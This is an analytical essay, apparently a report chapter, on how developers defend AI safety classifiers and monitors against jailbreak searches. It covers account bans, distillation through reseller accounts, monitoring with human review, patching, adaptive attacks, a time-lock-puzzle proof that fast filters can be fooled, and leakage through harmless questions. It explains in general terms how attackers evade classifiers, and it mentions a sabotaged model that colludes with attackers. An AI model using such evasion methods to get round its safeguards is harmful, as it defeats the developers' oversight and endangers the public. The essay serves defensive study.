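Developers say they do more than count flags. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes a team that detects and investigates suspicious activity, tries to identify who is responsible, bans the accounts and uses what it learned to improve the safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports results from this work, including operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic separately analyzed 832 accounts that it had found through automated safeguards and human investigation and banned for cyber misuse over a year. These are the company's own reports of its successes, and they can't show how many searches went unnoticed.

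The best evidence on how many accounts an attacker can get comes from companies that copied Claude's abilities. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese AI laboratories had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. They bought access from resellers, one of which ran over 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. An organised group can therefore get roughly as many accounts as the 33,000 in the illustration.

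Those accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, because many of the requests looked harmless individually. A jailbreak searcher's accounts would not last as long. In the illustration, each lasts 20 queries. A reseller who let a customer run such a search would quickly lose its accounts, and would presumably charge for that or refuse the business.

Resellers also make flags harder to trace. The large network mixed copying with requests from unrelated customers, so a flag on one of its accounts didn't identify the sender. Khilar cites a September 2026 figure from Anthropic for a service that relayed almost 300,000 customer requests through 5,380 accounts in ten days, or about six per account per day. If relayed traffic looks just like real users' traffic, a monitor that sees only the text can't tell them apart.

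Defenders can use other records to link accounts that they cannot link from the text. Anthropic traced the copying campaigns through network addresses, shared payment methods, synchronised timing and request metadata. A few such links may be enough to start finding the rest of a campaign. When Khilar gave the monitor 30% of a campaign's accounts, it found 96% to 100% of the full set, though it was also given the campaign's size and its thresholds were chosen with hindsight.

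An attacker's requests are harder to link when they go through several companies, because each company sees only its own part of the traffic. The copying campaigns, for example, also used Claude through outside cloud platforms. Anthropic therefore shares technical indicators with cloud providers and other AI developers. Privacy terms also limit linking, because a developer that doesn't retain a customer's requests can't compare new ones with earlier ones.

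Someone can open a hundred accounts with a hundred email addresses, but an identity check, such as one that requires a passport, makes a second account much harder to get. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it says were the routes fraudsters exploited most. Honest users lose their anonymity under these checks, and some have no acceptable document or live where the service isn't available. An attacker can still buy or borrow a verified account, and the checks don't affect a search on a surrogate model.

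### Catching a misuser with an unreliable monitor

Companies can also use flags against someone who has already found a jailbreak. In *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs*, Greenblatt (2024) argues that a company could contain the worst misuse this way even if its models stayed as easy to jailbreak as GPT-4 and Claude 2. Greenblatt assumes that getting help with a biological weapon would take hundreds or thousands of exchanges, much like many hours of expert advice. The company's monitors would then need to catch only one of those exchanges.

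The essay, which Redwood Research also published, describes a system in which a company removes dangerous biology from the training data of its main model. Users who need biology get a separate service, which requires identification such as a passport and costs perhaps five times as much. Several different monitors check the traffic there, and human experts review the most suspicious requests. If they find an attempt at bioterrorism, the company bans the user and reports them to the police. The company also permanently bans users who attempt a jailbreak.

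Suppose the experts can review one request in 1,000, and at that threshold the monitors catch a given harmful request only 5% of the time. Over 100 harmful requests, the chance of at least one catch is

$$1-(1-0.05)^{100}\approx 99.4\%$$

A classifier that missed 95% of harmful requests would be useless as a filter, but it could be a strong deterrent when combined with human review and real penalties. A person reads the exchange before any ban, so a virologist whose work is flagged gets a review instead of an automatic account closure. An average user would have one request reviewed in every 1,000.

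The 99.4% figure depends on how many requests the attacker needs. It falls to 79% with 30 requests, 40% with ten, and 5% with one. Greenblatt acknowledges that a model might help mainly through a few very good answers. He calls this a possible crux, although he doubts such use would help much.

This result also depends on independence between requests, as the false-ban calculation did. A jailbreak that fools the monitors once may fool them every time. Suppose one attacker in five has a method that the monitors never catch, while the others have a 6.25% chance of being caught on each request. The average per request is still 5%, but the company now catches only 80% of attackers. Greenblatt proposes making the monitors differ from one another, with different base models, different training data and different parts of the exchange hidden from each, in the hope that nobody can learn to fool them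 all before being banned. AISI found jailbreaks that kept working on new questions, which gives some reason to doubt this, but it did not risk being banned and didn't have to get past a varied set of monitors backed by human reviewers.

A 99.4% catch rate can also fail when many people attack. If 200 people try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70%. Greenblatt proposes that the company track the number of cases and shut down or substantially tighten its biology service once more than three investigations are open. This works only if the police and the company learn of the early cases soon enough.

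Greenblatt suggests that keeping the damage from cybercrime below $100 million might require stopping a model from answering more than about 100,000 criminal requests, so a company could miss many of them and still meet that goal. But it can't move hacking to a separate service, because ordinary programming uses the same skills. Checking every customer's passport may be impractical, and without that check a banned user can come back. Greenblatt's fallback is to estimate the total damage and impose identity checks if it grows too large. He concedes that privacy objections could block monitoring of the main service, but argues that users should stop expecting their requests to powerful models to be private.

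None of this protects a model whose weights anyone can download, since its users send the developer no queries and have no account to lose.

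## The defender's own search for holes, and the value of patching

Bans and investigations make it harder to search for holes in the classifier, but they don't close any. A developer can also search for holes itself and close the ones it finds. Its researchers can search much more easily than an outsider because they can see the classifier's scores and weights, send queries as fast as their machines allow, start before the model goes on sale, and cause flags without losing their accounts.

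The developer also has a harder task than the attacker, who needs only one hole. The developer has to find that same hole, or so many holes that few remain. Whether the developer's better conditions make up for this depends on how many holes there are and whether the two sides tend to find the same ones.

### A million bugs

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson gave an example in which a defender with far more resources than the attacker still loses. A large program has 1,000,000 bugs, and a tester would need 1,000,000,000 hours on average to find any particular one. Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army, wants to break into a British Army computer and can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian, who defends the computer, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and 10,000,000 hours of testing a year.

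If a million bugs each turn up once in a billion hours, testing finds one bug per 1,000 hours on average, so Paddy can expect to find one in his first year. Brian finds about 10,000, or 1% of the total, so there is a 99% chance that he has missed Paddy's. Anderson's printed figures for Brian, 100,000 bugs and 10%, would take 100,000,000 hours of testing, and correcting them strengthens his point.

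After $T$ hours, Brian has missed any given bug with probability $e^{-T/10^9}$. If he fixes everything he finds, Paddy's expected search grows as follows:

| Brian's hours of testing | Bugs found | Chance that he has found a given bug | Paddy's expected search afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 10,000 | 1% | 1,010 hours |
| 100 million | 95,000 | 9.5% | 1,105 hours |
| 1 billion | 632,000 | 63% | 2,718 hours |
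| 2.3 billion | 900,000 | 90% | 10,000 hours |

With 10 million hours of testing a year, Brian has only a 9.5% chance of finding Paddy's bug within ten years, although Anderson wrote that he would find it by then. Paddy will have found about nine more bugs in that time. Brian needs 230 years of testing to make Paddy's search take ten times as long.

Brian is 10,000 times as likely as Paddy to find any particular bug first. But with a million bugs, Paddy should still find about 100 of them first.

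Anderson considered three ways the defender might overcome the attacker's advantage. Perhaps only 1% of the bugs matter for security, in which case Paddy would need 100,000 hours to find one that does. A hundred helpers could supply those hours, which would still be only a hundredth of Brian's yearly effort. One fix might remove many bugs at once, as a new compiler might do for a common type of memory error. Or the designers could make the security-critical part of the program small enough to search completely. A classifier that reads free text has no obvious security-critical part that small, but the other two possibilities have counterparts in jailbreaking. Universal jailbreaks are presumably much rarer than narrow ones, and one round of retraining may block many similar attacks.

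### Closing a share of the holes

The same reasoning works for a classifier with $M$ equally findable holes. If each query has a chance $q$ of hitting a given hole, the attacker's expected search is $1/(Mq)$ queries. Once the developer has closed a fraction $f$ of the holes, it is

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)\,Mq}$$

so closing holes multiplies the attacker's cost by $1/(1-f)$. Closing half of them doubles it, closing 90% multiplies it by ten, and closing 99% multiplies it by a hundred. The first 10% hardly matters, since it adds only a ninth to the cost.

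The developer sees scores and weights, so suppose each of its queries is as useful as $s$ of the attacker's. After $T$ queries it has closed a fraction $f = 1-e^{-sqT}$ of the holes, so it needs about $2.3/(sq)$ queries to close 90% of them. That is $2.3\,M/s$ times as many as the attacker would need to find a first hole in the unpatched system.

In Anderson's example, with a million holes and no advantage per query, the developer has to search 2.3 million times as much as the attacker. If there were a thousand holes and the developer had an advantage of 100 per query, it would have to search only 23 times as much, which a large company can easily afford. Each further tenfold increase in the attacker's cost takes the same amount of extra searching. So the developer wins if the number of holes divided by its advantage per query, $M/s$, is small, but nobody knows $M$ for a real classifier.

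Some holes are easier to find than others, so the number a developer closes can be a poor measure of how much harder the attacker's search becomes. A system might have 100 easy holes, each with a one-in-100,000 chance of being found per query, and 900 hard ones, each with a one-in-ten-million chance. An attacker would need about 920 queries on average to find a hole. Closing only the easy holes would raise that twelvefold, to about 11,000, while closing only the hard ones, which are 90% of the total, would raise it to just 1,000.

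The developer's search is most useful when it finds the holes an attacker would find first. A program with white-box access may miss holes that people find, and the odd inputs it does find might never occur to a person. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) compared an automated search with human competitors on selected defences and scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of these cases, and the people collectively succeeded in all of them. More than 500 people took part, so the result doesn't show that one person is better than the program. But real attackers also work in large numbers, and only one of them has to succeed.

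### The symmetry that a hidden classifier breaks

Anderson's second argument concerns software whose bugs vary in difficulty. A year after the Paddy example, Anderson, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, asked whether publishing a program's source code helps attackers more than defenders. If an hour of testing has a chance $E_i$ of revealing bug $i$, then after $t$ hours of testing and fixing, the rate at which further testing reveals bugs is

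$$E(t)=\sum_i E_i\,e^{-E_i t}\approx\frac{K}{t}$$

where $K$ depends on the quality of the original code. (The main text of the paper omits the factor $E_i$ in front of the exponential, but the proof in the appendix includes it.)

The approximation holds when the bugs are spread evenly across orders of magnitude of difficulty, with about as many that take 10 to 100 hours to find as take 100 to 1,000. Testing for $t$ hours then removes most of the bugs that take less than $t$ hours to find and few of the harder ones. An attacker's expected search is $t/K$, so the defender has to do ten times as much total testing to make it ten times longer. This is much worse for the defender than equal holes, for which each tenfold increase takes the same amount of extra testing.

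Now let the vendor keep the source code secret, which makes every bug $\lambda$ times harder to find. (In a later restatement of the argument, Anderson, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, cites an estimate that $\lambda$ lies between 3 and 5 for mature software.) If the defender's testers lack the code too, they have done only $t/\lambda$ hours' worth of effective testing, and the attacker's rate of finding bugs is

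$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\cdot\frac{K}{t/\lambda}=\frac{K}{t}$$

Secrecy slows the attacker, but it has also left more bugs to find, and these two effects cancel out. Anderson concluded that in an ideal world, openness helps attack and defence equally.

If the defender's testers have the code and the attacker doesn't, $\lambda$ doesn't cancel, and the attacker's rate falls to $K/(\lambda t)$. A developer with a hidden classifier is in this position, because it can search using the classifier's scores and weights while outsiders see only the verdicts.

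Anderson considered this case and thought the advantage would soon disappear in ordinary software. A few dozen employees test a product with the source code, and then tens of thousands of outsiders test it without. For $t_{\text{in}}$ hours of inside testing and $t_{\text{out}}$ hours of outside testing, the attacker's rate under his model is

$$\frac{K}{\lambda\,t_{\text{in}}+t_{\text{out}}}$$

and he expected the outside hours to outweigh the inside ones even with $\lambda=100$. A safety classifier is different in this respect, because the developer can automate the search and do most of it in private, so $t_{\text{in}}$ can be large. Few outsiders look for jailbreaks in order to report them.

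By this formula, publishing the classifier would benefit the defender only if it attracted more than $(\lambda-1)\,t_{\text{in}}$ hours of helpful outside testing. At $\lambda=10$, that is nine times the developer's own effort. The advantage of keeping the classifier hidden shrinks if attackers can search on a good surrogate, since that lowers $\lambda$.

The model makes strong assumptions, which Anderson lists: there are enough bugs for statistics to apply, the bugs are independent, testers come across them at random, and the vendor fixes each one as soon as someone finds it. He notes that IBM used to fix bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them. He also warns that the vendor's paid testers are often much worse at finding flaws than hostile outsiders.

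One of his cases shows what can happen when hardly any outsiders look for flaws. Banks used specialised processors of fairly obscure design to protect the PINs of cash-machine cards, and for some 20 years few people outside the payment industry took any interest in them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. The vulnerabilities were related, so the first attacks made the rest easier to find.

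### Patches that close a family, and patches that open new holes

Related holes can also help the defender, because one fix may close many of them. If a classifier has 1,000 holes and each query has a one-in-a-million chance of finding any given hole, a developer whose queries are no more effective than an attacker's needs about 2.3 million queries to close 90% of the holes one at a time. If the holes fall into ten families of 100, and fixing one hole closes its whole family, the developer needs only about 19,000 queries to close nine families.

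In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether patches work this way. They argued that a decade of research had failed to produce models that resist every attack, and that developers should instead watch for new jailbreaks and block each type soon after it appears. They tested six published jailbreak methods on three language models, each behind an input classifier. They gave the defence one successful example of each method. Another language model wrote 1,000 variations for each method, and the researchers retrained the classifier on these and on harmless requests.

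Retraining cut the success rate of the same six methods more than 240-fold, and that of altered versions the classifier had not seen more than 15-fold. The researchers adjusted the threshold to hold refusals steady, and refusals of ordinary chat requests rose only slightly. That result may make the method look better than it is, because the retraining used requests from the same public collection as the test. Producing more variations improved the defence a great deal, while using a more capable model to write them helped only modestly.

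If these rates carried over to real attacks, an attacker would need over 240 times as many attempts with a known method and over 15 times as many with a modified version of it. An attacker who invented a new method might not need any more attempts than before. The researchers prepared the altered versions in advance, so no attacker adapted to the retrained classifier. They also assumed that the developer could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, which is harder when the attacker sends few requests and tells nobody.

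Peng and colleagues' models are now old, but developers have since adopted their approach. Anthropic's fix after the Amazon report, for example, blocks the reported technique about as reliably as Peng and colleagues' classifier blocked methods it had seen. Neither result measures how well these defenses would block an attacker's next variation.

A company that hosts its own classifier can patch more effectively than most software vendors. Anderson relays an argument by the security researcher Eric Rescorla that fixing vulnerabilities may do net harm. Rescorla argues that so many bugs remain after a patch that the program is barely harder to attack, while publishing the patch shows attackers how to break into every machine whose owner hasn't installed it. One update to a hosted classifier protects all users at once, and outsiders can't compare the old and new weights to find out what was fixed.

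Retraining can undo part of the gain from patching by opening new holes. Suppose each update closes half of the open holes and opens 100 new ones. A classifier that starts with 1,000 holes then has 600 after the first update, 400 after the second and 300 after the third, and the number levels off at 200. The average number of attempts an attacker needs to find a hole rises about fivefold, and further updates don't raise it any more. Anderson describes a similar balance in software, where new code adds bugs about as fast as testers remove old ones. To make the search harder still, the developer has to close a larger share of the holes with each update, or change less each time so that fewer new ones open.

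### OpenAI's automated search

OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours, in Nvidia A100 equivalents, on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). A thousand A100s would take about a month to do that much computing. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU hour, it would have cost over $1.4 million, several thousand times what AISI paid for queries alone in its search against OpenAI's earlier classifier.

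OpenAI tested the jailbreaks on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can take hundreds of steps each. It measured the share of tasks an attacker could complete with all safeguards running. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks under the best jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced its ability to do the tasks. With the safeguards on, the same jailbreak succeeded on 10.0% of tasks, and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

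The drop from 10% to zero is for one attack and doesn't measure $f$, the share of holes that the search closed. The UK AI Security Institute, which had unusually detailed access, still found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of its own testing, so OpenAI's search had left some holes open. To measure how much the patching helped, OpenAI could repeat its search on the strengthened system and compare the time needed to find a universal jailbreak before and after.

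A developer could also estimate the effect of its patches by comparing the holes it found with those that outside testers find in the unpatched version. If the testers find 20 holes and the developer had already found 15 of them, its patches stop about three-quarters of what such testers find and should make their search about four times longer. Testers find easy holes more often than hard ones, so the estimate gives more weight to the easy holes, which matter most. It applies only to attackers who search in the same way as the testers.

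OpenAI also gave outside testers live access to the classifiers' labels and to the written reasoning of the model that makes the final blocking decision, neither of which real attackers see. In Anderson's terms, this access moves the testers' hours from $t_{\text{out}}$ to $t_{\text{in}}$, where each hour counts $\lambda$ times as much.

A developer may know about a hole and leave it open. On a deliberately hard set of test cases, GPT-5.6's monitoring system flagged 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones. OpenAI can see which cases the system missed, but many of the cases are borderline, and a classifier strict enough to catch them all would presumably block more legitimate work. The limit on false positives therefore also limits how large $f$ can get, no matter how well the developer searches.

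For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran the jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing, which shows whether retraining has reopened old holes. It also ran new automated searches with its latest attack models, which can find holes that the reruns would miss.

### Defences that stand still

*The Attacker Moves Second* is the most-cited evidence against defences of this kind. Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. Most were meant to stop prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email. The others were meant to stop jailbreaks. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

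| Type of defence | Number tested | Success rate of the adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | 3 | Over 95% for all three |
| Training on known attacks | 3 | 96% for one, 100% for two |
| Separate classifier | 4 | 71% for one, over 90% for three |
| Secret check unknown to the attacker | 2 | 95% for one; the attack got past the other in every case |

The researchers considered three levels of access: white-box, output with scores, and output alone. Against the four classifiers, their automated search received both the verdict and the classifier's confidence score, which a hidden classifier would not show. The results therefore don't establish how well the search would work with verdicts alone. At least three of the four classifiers were also small models by current standards.

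Against one of the secret checks, the search succeeded 95% of the time with full knowledge of how the defence worked and 76% of the time without that knowledge. The difference gives a rough idea of how much secrecy helped.

Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence would fail, not what resources breaking it would take, and they allowed themselves a large amount of computing. They argue that a defence that a cluster of GPUs can break within a day isn't secure in the way cryptography is. That is true, but needing a day on a cluster may still deter many attackers, and the success rates don't show what resources each attack used.

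Defenders can also reply that these 12 defences were fixed. The researchers attacked each one separately, and nobody watched the queries, closed accounts or retrained anything in response. Deployed systems do change. OpenAI, for example, says that it strengthened its cybersecurity safeguards with every launch after February 2026, and that it used the universal jailbreaks from its own search to improve GPT-5.6's coverage. A 90% success rate against a fixed defence shows the result of one round, but not how long the jailbreak would last or how much work it would take to find the next one.

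The reply is fair, but it depends on patches still working after attackers adapt to them, and the three defences trained on known attacks give reason to doubt that. The adaptive search raised the attack success rate against one of them from a reported 2% to 96%. Peng and colleagues' patches did much better against altered attacks, but those attacks were not adapted to the patches. Nasr and colleagues add that, in work on image classifiers, training gave meaningful robustness only when researchers kept searching for new attacks during training, and only against the kinds of attack they searched for. A developer that keeps searching and retraining comes closer to that kind of training than one that waits for reports.

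The speed of the developer's response matters as well as the quality of the patch. If an attacker needs one day to find a jailbreak and the developer needs seven to notice and close it, the attacker has a working jailbreak 88% of the time. If patching makes each new search take ten days, the figure falls to 41%. If the developer also notices and closes each jailbreak in one day, it falls to 9%.

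## Attacks for which a hidden boundary does not matter

Secrecy, bans and patches make it harder to search for an input that a classifier wrongly lets through, but they do much less against an attacker who doesn't have to search. Cryptographers have proved that some models would answer harmful prompts that no fast classifier can tell from harmless ones. Other researchers have shown that an attacker can work out a forbidden answer by asking individually harmless questions.

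### Prompts that no fast classifier can tell apart

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, asked whether a developer can always build an efficient input classifier. They published a revised version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, at ICLR 2026. In their setting, the classifier can learn from data and from queries to the main model, but it can't see the model's weights while in use and has much less computing power than the model. It must also let through nearly all prompts from some large and varied source of harmless ones.

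They prove that for any such source there exist a model and a way of generating harmful prompts with three properties:

- The model answers the harmful prompts almost exactly as an unsafe model would answer the same requests stated openly.
- On harmless prompts, the model almost always behaves like an ordinary one.
- No classifier that runs much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the harmless ones, except with a very small advantage.

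The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed these in 1996 as a way to send messages that can't be read until later. Anyone can make such a puzzle quickly, but solving it takes a set number of steps, $t$, that must be done in sequence, so extra processors don't help. Nobody has proved that the best-known design has this property, though decades of experience support it. The proof also requires the puzzle to look like random noise to anyone who hasn't had time to solve it.

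Harmless prompts contain a lot of randomness, because people can ask for the same thing in many ways. In the proof, the harmful prompts differ from harmless ones only in something that looks like this randomness until someone has done the $t$ steps of work, which the model has time to do but the classifier doesn't. If a fast classifier could separate the two kinds of prompt, it could also tell an unsolved puzzle from noise, which the proof assumes no fast algorithm can do.

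A classifier's advantage $\delta$ is the gap between the share of harmful prompts it blocks and the share of harmless ones it blocks. Therefore

$$P(\text{block}\mid\text{harmful})\le P(\text{block}\mid\text{harmless})+\delta$$

Suppose a classifier has a false-positive rate of 0.05% and $\delta$ is 0.1%. The classifier then blocks at most 0.15% of the harmful prompts, and the attacker nearly always succeeds on the first try. The attacker would also go through about 6,700 exchanges before the account collected ten flags.

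Hiding the classifier adds no protection here. The attacker needs a rough idea of how much computing the classifier uses, but doesn't need to know its rules, weights, scores or threshold. The inequality holds for every classifier that runs within the time limit, so the developer can't avoid it by retraining the classifier, choosing between classifiers at random or replacing them every week.

Ball and colleagues also prove stronger versions for a model that cooperates with the attacker. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, even a classifier with far more computing power than the model fails, as long as it can't break standard encryption. This could describe a sabotaged model, but Ball and colleagues acknowledge that such settings may be uncommon. They extend the result to classifiers that rewrite prompts instead of blocking them, though the full theorem again requires a shared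 key.

### From a theorem to a deployed system

The theorem proves only that vulnerable models exist, although Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presents the result as one that should hold for any filter-based system. The model in the proof has a special mode in which it recognises a puzzle, solves it and follows the instructions it finds. Nobody has shown that a commercial model does this with real time-lock puzzles.

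Ball and colleagues reply that an outside body may have to guard a model whose internals it can't see, so its classifier would have to work for every possible model. That is a good reason for a regulator to worry, but a developer needs a classifier for only one model, which it trained itself. The 2025 version concedes that the constructed model may behave in a contrived way, but points out that flaws that first looked artificial have led to real attacks, such as the 2016 theft of over $60 million through Ethereum contracts.

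The theorem also requires a large gap in computing power. It covers classifiers that take fewer than about $t^{\epsilon}$ steps, for some $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. If $\epsilon$ were one half and $t$ were a trillion, the limit would be about a million steps. The theorem doesn't rule out a good classifier with a tenth of the model's computing power. Ball and colleagues go further than their proof when they conclude that spending on safety "must match or exceed" spending on capability. They compare Llama Guard 4, with about 12 billion parameters, to the much larger GPT-5. But the theorem depends on the number of sequential steps, which a parameter count doesn't measure.

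Their experiments are a limited test of the theory. They tested two small public classifiers on 1,097 known jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard 2 let through 34% and ShieldGemma 79%. When the prompts were disguised so that reading them took some computation, Llama Guard 2 let through 66% to 88%, depending on the disguise, and ShieldGemma 78% to 92%. Both classifiers missed at least a third of the undisguised prompts, so these results don't show how a stronger classifier would do.

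Quanta Magazine also describes follow-up work by Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues, who used the same gap in computing power to get forbidden answers from Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Fairoze told the magazine, "We didn't really use any actual cryptography." The attack is therefore practical but lacks the theorem's guarantee. A developer may be able to train a classifier to recognise such prompts, but training would not help a fast classifier against the prompts in the proof.

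### When the classifier sees more than the prompt

The attack in the theorem on input classifiers does not disguise the model's reply. If the reply contains recognisable weapons instructions, a classifier that reads it can block it, however well the attacker disguised the request.

Ball and colleagues therefore prove a separate theorem for output classifiers, which receive both the prompt and the reply. For every model and prompt, there is a modified model whose replies are harmful under some measure of harm, but no efficient classifier can tell them from the original model's replies. This holds even if the classifier has more computing power than the model. The measure of harm represents a reply's eventual effect on the world, and computing it may take far longer than either the model or the classifier can run. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion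 of certain clients.

The proof constructs the measure of harm together with the model. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes this explicit in its restatement, where results that were benign under the original criterion count as harmful under the new one. The new criterion isn't arbitrary, since a user who did the long calculation could recover what was hidden in the model's reply. But the theorem doesn't show that a developer will fail to recognise a kind of harm it has already defined when the model's answers aren't hidden.

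Ball and colleagues accept that output classifiers are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested such a case, using a simple program that checked each reply for secret values on a fixed list. No secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks, while every other defence eventually failed. If the attempts were independent, this would put the leak rate below about 0.02% with 95% confidence, for attacks like those in the test. A fixed list can't cover instructions for making a pathogen, because a model can express them in countless ways. Such instructions are still much easier to recognise as harmful than a business plan whose harm appears years later.

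Both theorems concern classifiers with no access to the main model's activations (its internal values), so they don't cover classifiers that read them. To obey a disguised request, the model must first interpret it, and its activations may then reveal what the prompt concealed. A small probe can use the results of that computation without repeating it. The probe may still fail to detect the request in the activations, and a sabotaged model might represent the request in an unusual way.

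### Learning from harmless answers

An attacker can also stay on the permitted side of the boundary. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, distinguish attackers who want a model to write something forbidden from those who want to learn something forbidden. The second kind can ask about related facts, each with ordinary uses, and work out the forbidden information from the replies. No single reply breaks a rule, so the attacker can succeed even if the classifier judges every exchange correctly.

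To measure this, they compare the probability that the attacker gives to the correct answer before and after the questions. They define impermissible information leakage as

$$\text{IIL}=p_{\text{after}}\,\log_2\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}$$

If the attacker's confidence rises from 10% to 90%, the leakage is 2.85 bits. If it rises from 0.1% to 0.9%, the ratio is the same but the leakage is only 0.03 bits, because the factor in front of the logarithm is much smaller when the attacker still has almost no idea of the answer. When several answers would be dangerous to know, the measure adds up the leakage for each. It does not count any confidence the attacker gains in harmless conclusions.

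Glukhov and colleagues tested the approach on multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a public set used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. They kept 126 questions on biology, 283 on chemistry and 335 on cybersecurity, each flagged as unsafe by at least one of two public classifiers. The attackers were models with about 7 to 12 billion parameters, which could send six queries per question to a model about ten times as large. Three classifiers screened the inputs, and two of them also checked the replies. For comparison, the researchers gave an automated jailbreak method the same task.

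On average, the harmless questions gave the attacker more information than the jailbreaks did and were flagged less often. In one biology example, the harmless questions raised the attacker's confidence in the correct option from 10% to 98.5%, a leakage of 3.25 bits, while the jailbreak method raised it to 80%, a leakage of 2.4 bits. The harmless questions also worked against a model that the researchers had trained to forget dangerous material, even though this training had cut the model's own score on the biology questions from 82% to 44%.

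The approach failed when the attacking model left out context that its questions needed, or when the answer was a single fact that other facts couldn't reveal. The test made the attacker's task easier than a real one, since choosing among four options takes less knowledge than writing a working procedure. The experts who wrote WMDP didn't consider its questions explicitly dangerous. The test measured leakage against what a small model already knew, so some of the leakage may be material that anyone could find in a textbook.

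### A limit on leakage, and why it fails

Suppose a developer keeps the average leakage from any single query at or below $\varepsilon$. Glukhov and colleagues claim that the leakage $L_k$ from $k$ queries then satisfies

$$L_k\le k\varepsilon+\sum_{j=2}^{k}D_j$$

where $D_j$ measures how much reply $j$ depends on the earlier replies once the true answer is fixed. If the truth fully determines every reply, each $D_j$ is zero and leakage can only add up. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ bits, 100 queries could then leak at most one bit.

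A small example contradicts this. The answer is equally likely to be A, B or C, and only A would be dangerous to know. The service refuses every question except "Is it A or B?" and "Is it A or C?", which it answers truthfully. Each question has a two-thirds chance of getting a yes, which raises the chance of A from a third to a half, so each question leaks $\tfrac13\log_2\tfrac32$, or 0.195 bits, on average. The claimed limit for the two questions together is therefore 0.39 bits. But two yeses prove that the answer is A, so the actual average leak is $\tfrac13\log_2 3$, or 0.53 bits.

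The end of the proof mistakenly treats a sum over the dangerous answers as if it covered all answers. The limit does hold for ordinary mutual information, which counts everything the attacker learns. A developer could limit that quantity instead, but this would also restrict how much people learn about harmless answers. The failure matters in practice because an attacker would look for the very questions whose answers reveal more together than separately.

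Even a correct limit would be hard to apply, because the developer would have to find the most revealing query anyone could send for each forbidden question and each level of prior knowledge an attacker might have.

### What honest users lose

Glukhov and colleagues describe one way to limit how much a single query can leak. The service gives its normal reply with probability $\varepsilon/L_{\max}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the limit and $L_{\max}$ is the most that an unprotected reply could leak, and otherwise returns something uninformative. If the worst reply leaks one bit and the limit is 0.01 bits, the service answers 1% of the requests it protects this way, so honest users who send those requests get 1% of the usual benefit. An attacker who can resend the same request 100 times, with a new random choice each time, has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer.

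They also derive a more general trade-off that doesn't depend on this scheme. What an honest user can learn from a reply is at most the sum of three quantities:

- the permitted leakage $\varepsilon$;
- the uncertainty that would remain about the user's question if the forbidden answer were known;
- the information that the reply gives about permitted answers to the forbidden question.

A student can still learn a lot if their question has little to do with the forbidden one, because the middle quantity is large. That quantity is zero for a vaccine researcher who needs the forbidden fact itself, and a strict limit on leakage keeps the fact from both the researcher and the attacker.

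### Options for the defender

More computing power helps against disguised prompts. A classifier as powerful as the main model could do the computation needed to read them, but running it on every exchange would roughly double the total computation. A text classifier that uses much less computation can't reliably decide which exchanges to send to the strong one, because in the theorem's setting it would select harmful and harmless prompts at nearly the same rate. If it passed on 5.5% of harmless prompts, the share that Anthropic's probe escalates, the strong classifier would receive only about 5.5% of the harmful ones. An attacker who needs one answer would then have a 94.5% chance of avoiding the strong classifier, but one who needs 100 answers would have less than a 1% chance of avoiding it every time. Anthropic's first stage reads activations, so this limit on text classifiers doesn't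 apply to it.

Ball and colleagues argue that intelligence can't be separated from judgement, and they favour putting judgement inside the model. The model that works out what a request means is well placed to refuse it. But refusal training alone is unreliable, and a developer can't depend on the judgement of a model it suspects is unsafe. Better judgement about single requests also does little against an attack made up of harmless questions, since each of them deserves an answer.

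For those, the developer would have to look at many questions together. This cross-query monitoring could detect that several requests point towards the same forbidden answer, but a student working through a textbook may send a similar set, and an attacker can spread six questions over several accounts. Monitoring may also help a little against disguised prompts, because a very small advantage on each prompt can add up, although with $\delta=0.1\%$ the total over 100 independently generated prompts is at most 10%.

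A classifier that reads one exchange at a time can reduce leakage from harmless questions only by blocking some of them. Fable 5's original safety margin did this for biology. When Anthropic later narrowed the margin, it presumably accepted more leakage to make the model more useful. To decide how much leakage is acceptable, a developer could measure how much better people do on dangerous questions when they have the model's harmless answers than when they have only textbooks and a search engine.

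## Measured search costs on deployed systems

Developers and outside testers have measured how much effort it takes to find jailbreaks of several commercial systems. Some tests count hours, others queries or dollars, and the tests differ in how much help they give the attacker. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) gives the cost of an automated search run at the nonprofit FAR.AI, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares the effort experts needed.

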